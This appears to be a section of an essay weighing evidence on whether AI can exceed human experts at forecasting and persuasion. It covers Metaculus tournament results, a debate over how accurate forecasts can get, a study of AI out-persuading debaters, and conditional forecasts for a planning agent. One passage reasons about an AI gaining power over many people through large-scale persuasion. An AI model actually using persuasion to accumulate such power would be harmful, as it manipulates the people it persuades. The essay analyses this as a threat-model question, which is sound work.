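Much of the evidence comes from Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast the same events. When Metaculus (2026) launched a continuous comparison in February, people still forecast better than AI systems. It projected that AI models would pass its ordinary users as a group by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By May the standard models were approaching the ordinary users' group performance but had not passed it.

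Specialised systems do better. They use the same language models but add a program that divides up the research, searches for sources and compares several forecasts. One of them came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament with about fifty questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable on ForecastBench, a separate test that it runs.

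A bot won Metaculus's summer forecasting cup on September 5, 2026, though the site's users had given bots only a 15% chance of winning. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also took second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, a man in Texas, built the winning bot by himself and spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

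This result is less decisive than it sounds. Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions, and Preseen's system, which came third in spring, was at one point fortieth in the summer cup. The human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover only about the next four months. *Telling the Future* compares such results to exhibition matches.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions as already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, the tournament results support at most "soon to be". Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly in teams. A tie between AI and individual forecasters would fit that prediction if both were close to the limit of what can be predicted, but it could also be a temporary result of AI reaching the human level as it continues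 to improve.

AI may add power even without forecasting more accurately than people. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch sells one for a few dollars and produces it in ten minutes. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the betting market Kalshi. He did it by quickly finding many small mispricings, and he told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat it because the easy money was gone. This counts against premise 4, since an agent can profit from being faster and cheaper than people at the same level of skill. His case also shows how competition can use up such an advantage.

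### How much room is left at the top

Daniel Reeves argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) that forecasts are already almost as accurate as they can be. In 2010 he and his co-authors compared prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with simple statistical models. The markets' typical errors were only about 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting in the next few years.

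Reeves still expects AI to become vastly superhuman at most things, though not at forecasting. He rejects others' inference from forecasting that AI will be weak, and compares it to drawing the same conclusion from Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

Scott Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become much better than the best people at forecasting too. He replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for instance by capping what teams can spend on players. He compares sports with world events using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The sports markets improved on this by 0.04, and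 Metaculus's professionals improved on it by 0.13 for world events.

The sports markets did as well as a forecaster who is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time, and the professionals did as well as one who is always 86% sure and right 86% of the time. This comparison shows that sports are a poor guide to world events, but the gap also depends on which questions were asked. Forecasters would score better in a tournament whose questions had more obvious answers, even if the world were no more predictable.

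Alexander then estimates how good AI could become at forecasting, using a scale on which GPT-4 scores zero and a perfect forecaster about 100. He says many of the values are approximations or guesses.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Best standard AI model | 20 |
| Metaculus users as a group | 25 |
| Best specialised AI system | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in good conditions | 40–50 |
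| AI limit, if it gains as much as markets gained over simple models | 56 |
| AI limit, if it gains as much as the best team gained over professionals | 65 |
| AI limit, if people are as far from perfect as they are at chess | 85 |

At the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, the best AI systems would pass the professionals in about six months and reach 56 in about two and a half years. The last three rows are analogies and don't measure the ceiling.

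Alexander calculates that when a market puts an event at 50% and the event happens, an AI at 56 would on average have forecast 54%, and an AI at 85 would have forecast 62%. These gains over the market can reflect a larger advantage in picking the right side. If an AI always forecasts either 64% or 36% when the market is at 50%, and events happen as often as it forecasts, its average forecast for the events that happen is 0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 0.54, but it picks the right side 64% of the time. To average 62% in the same way, it would have to pick the right side about 74% of the time.

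Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. People who trusted the trend that more computing power yields better models forecast it more accurately. The repeated underestimates may be one long run of bad luck, since all the questions depend on the same trend. If not, the best forecasters could still improve substantially on an important subject.

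If AI forecasters stop improving near the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will look stronger. But a plateau could also come from the training methods, or from language models learning mostly from what people write. Continued improvement would be easier to interpret, because an AI that clearly beat the best human teams would show that those teams had not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy.

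### Persuasion in a single conversation

Narayanan and Kapoor's other test was persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The study is evidence against premise 3's claim that experts are already close to the limit. It does not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests, because many people are glad to have donated even though it costs them money. Reeves expects AI to excel at most things and accepts persuasion as a fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but in July he was still not convinced that AI had become superhuman at persuasion.

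The results also provide little evidence about the long-term control that Heninger and Johnson had in mind. A conversation lasts minutes, and the persuader hardly needs to predict because it sees how the other person reacts to each message. Someone who gives may later regret it or hear the opposite case from a friend.

But power over many people may not require long-term control over any of them. Suppose a canvasser persuades 2% of the people she speaks to to donate, and an AI persuades 6%. From a million separate conversations, the AI would get about 60,000 donations instead of 20,000. If people decided independently, the total would be predictable even if each decision weren't. It would be much less predictable if people influenced one another, or if a newspaper exposed the campaign and made everyone suspicious at once.

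### The forecasts a planner would need

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but a planner needs *conditional* forecasts of what will happen if it takes a particular action. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there told Astral Codex Ten that AI systems are probably still worse than the best people at conditional questions.

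Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a recession makes voters turn to the opposition. A forecaster who hears that the opposition will win should expect a weak economy, even though the opposition did not cause the weakness. The institute is studying whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation in Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which nobody can do with a real election.

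Long-range forecasts by AI are almost entirely untested. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. A ten-year forecast an AI makes today cannot be scored until 2036. Premise 3 is supposed to matter most over such long periods.
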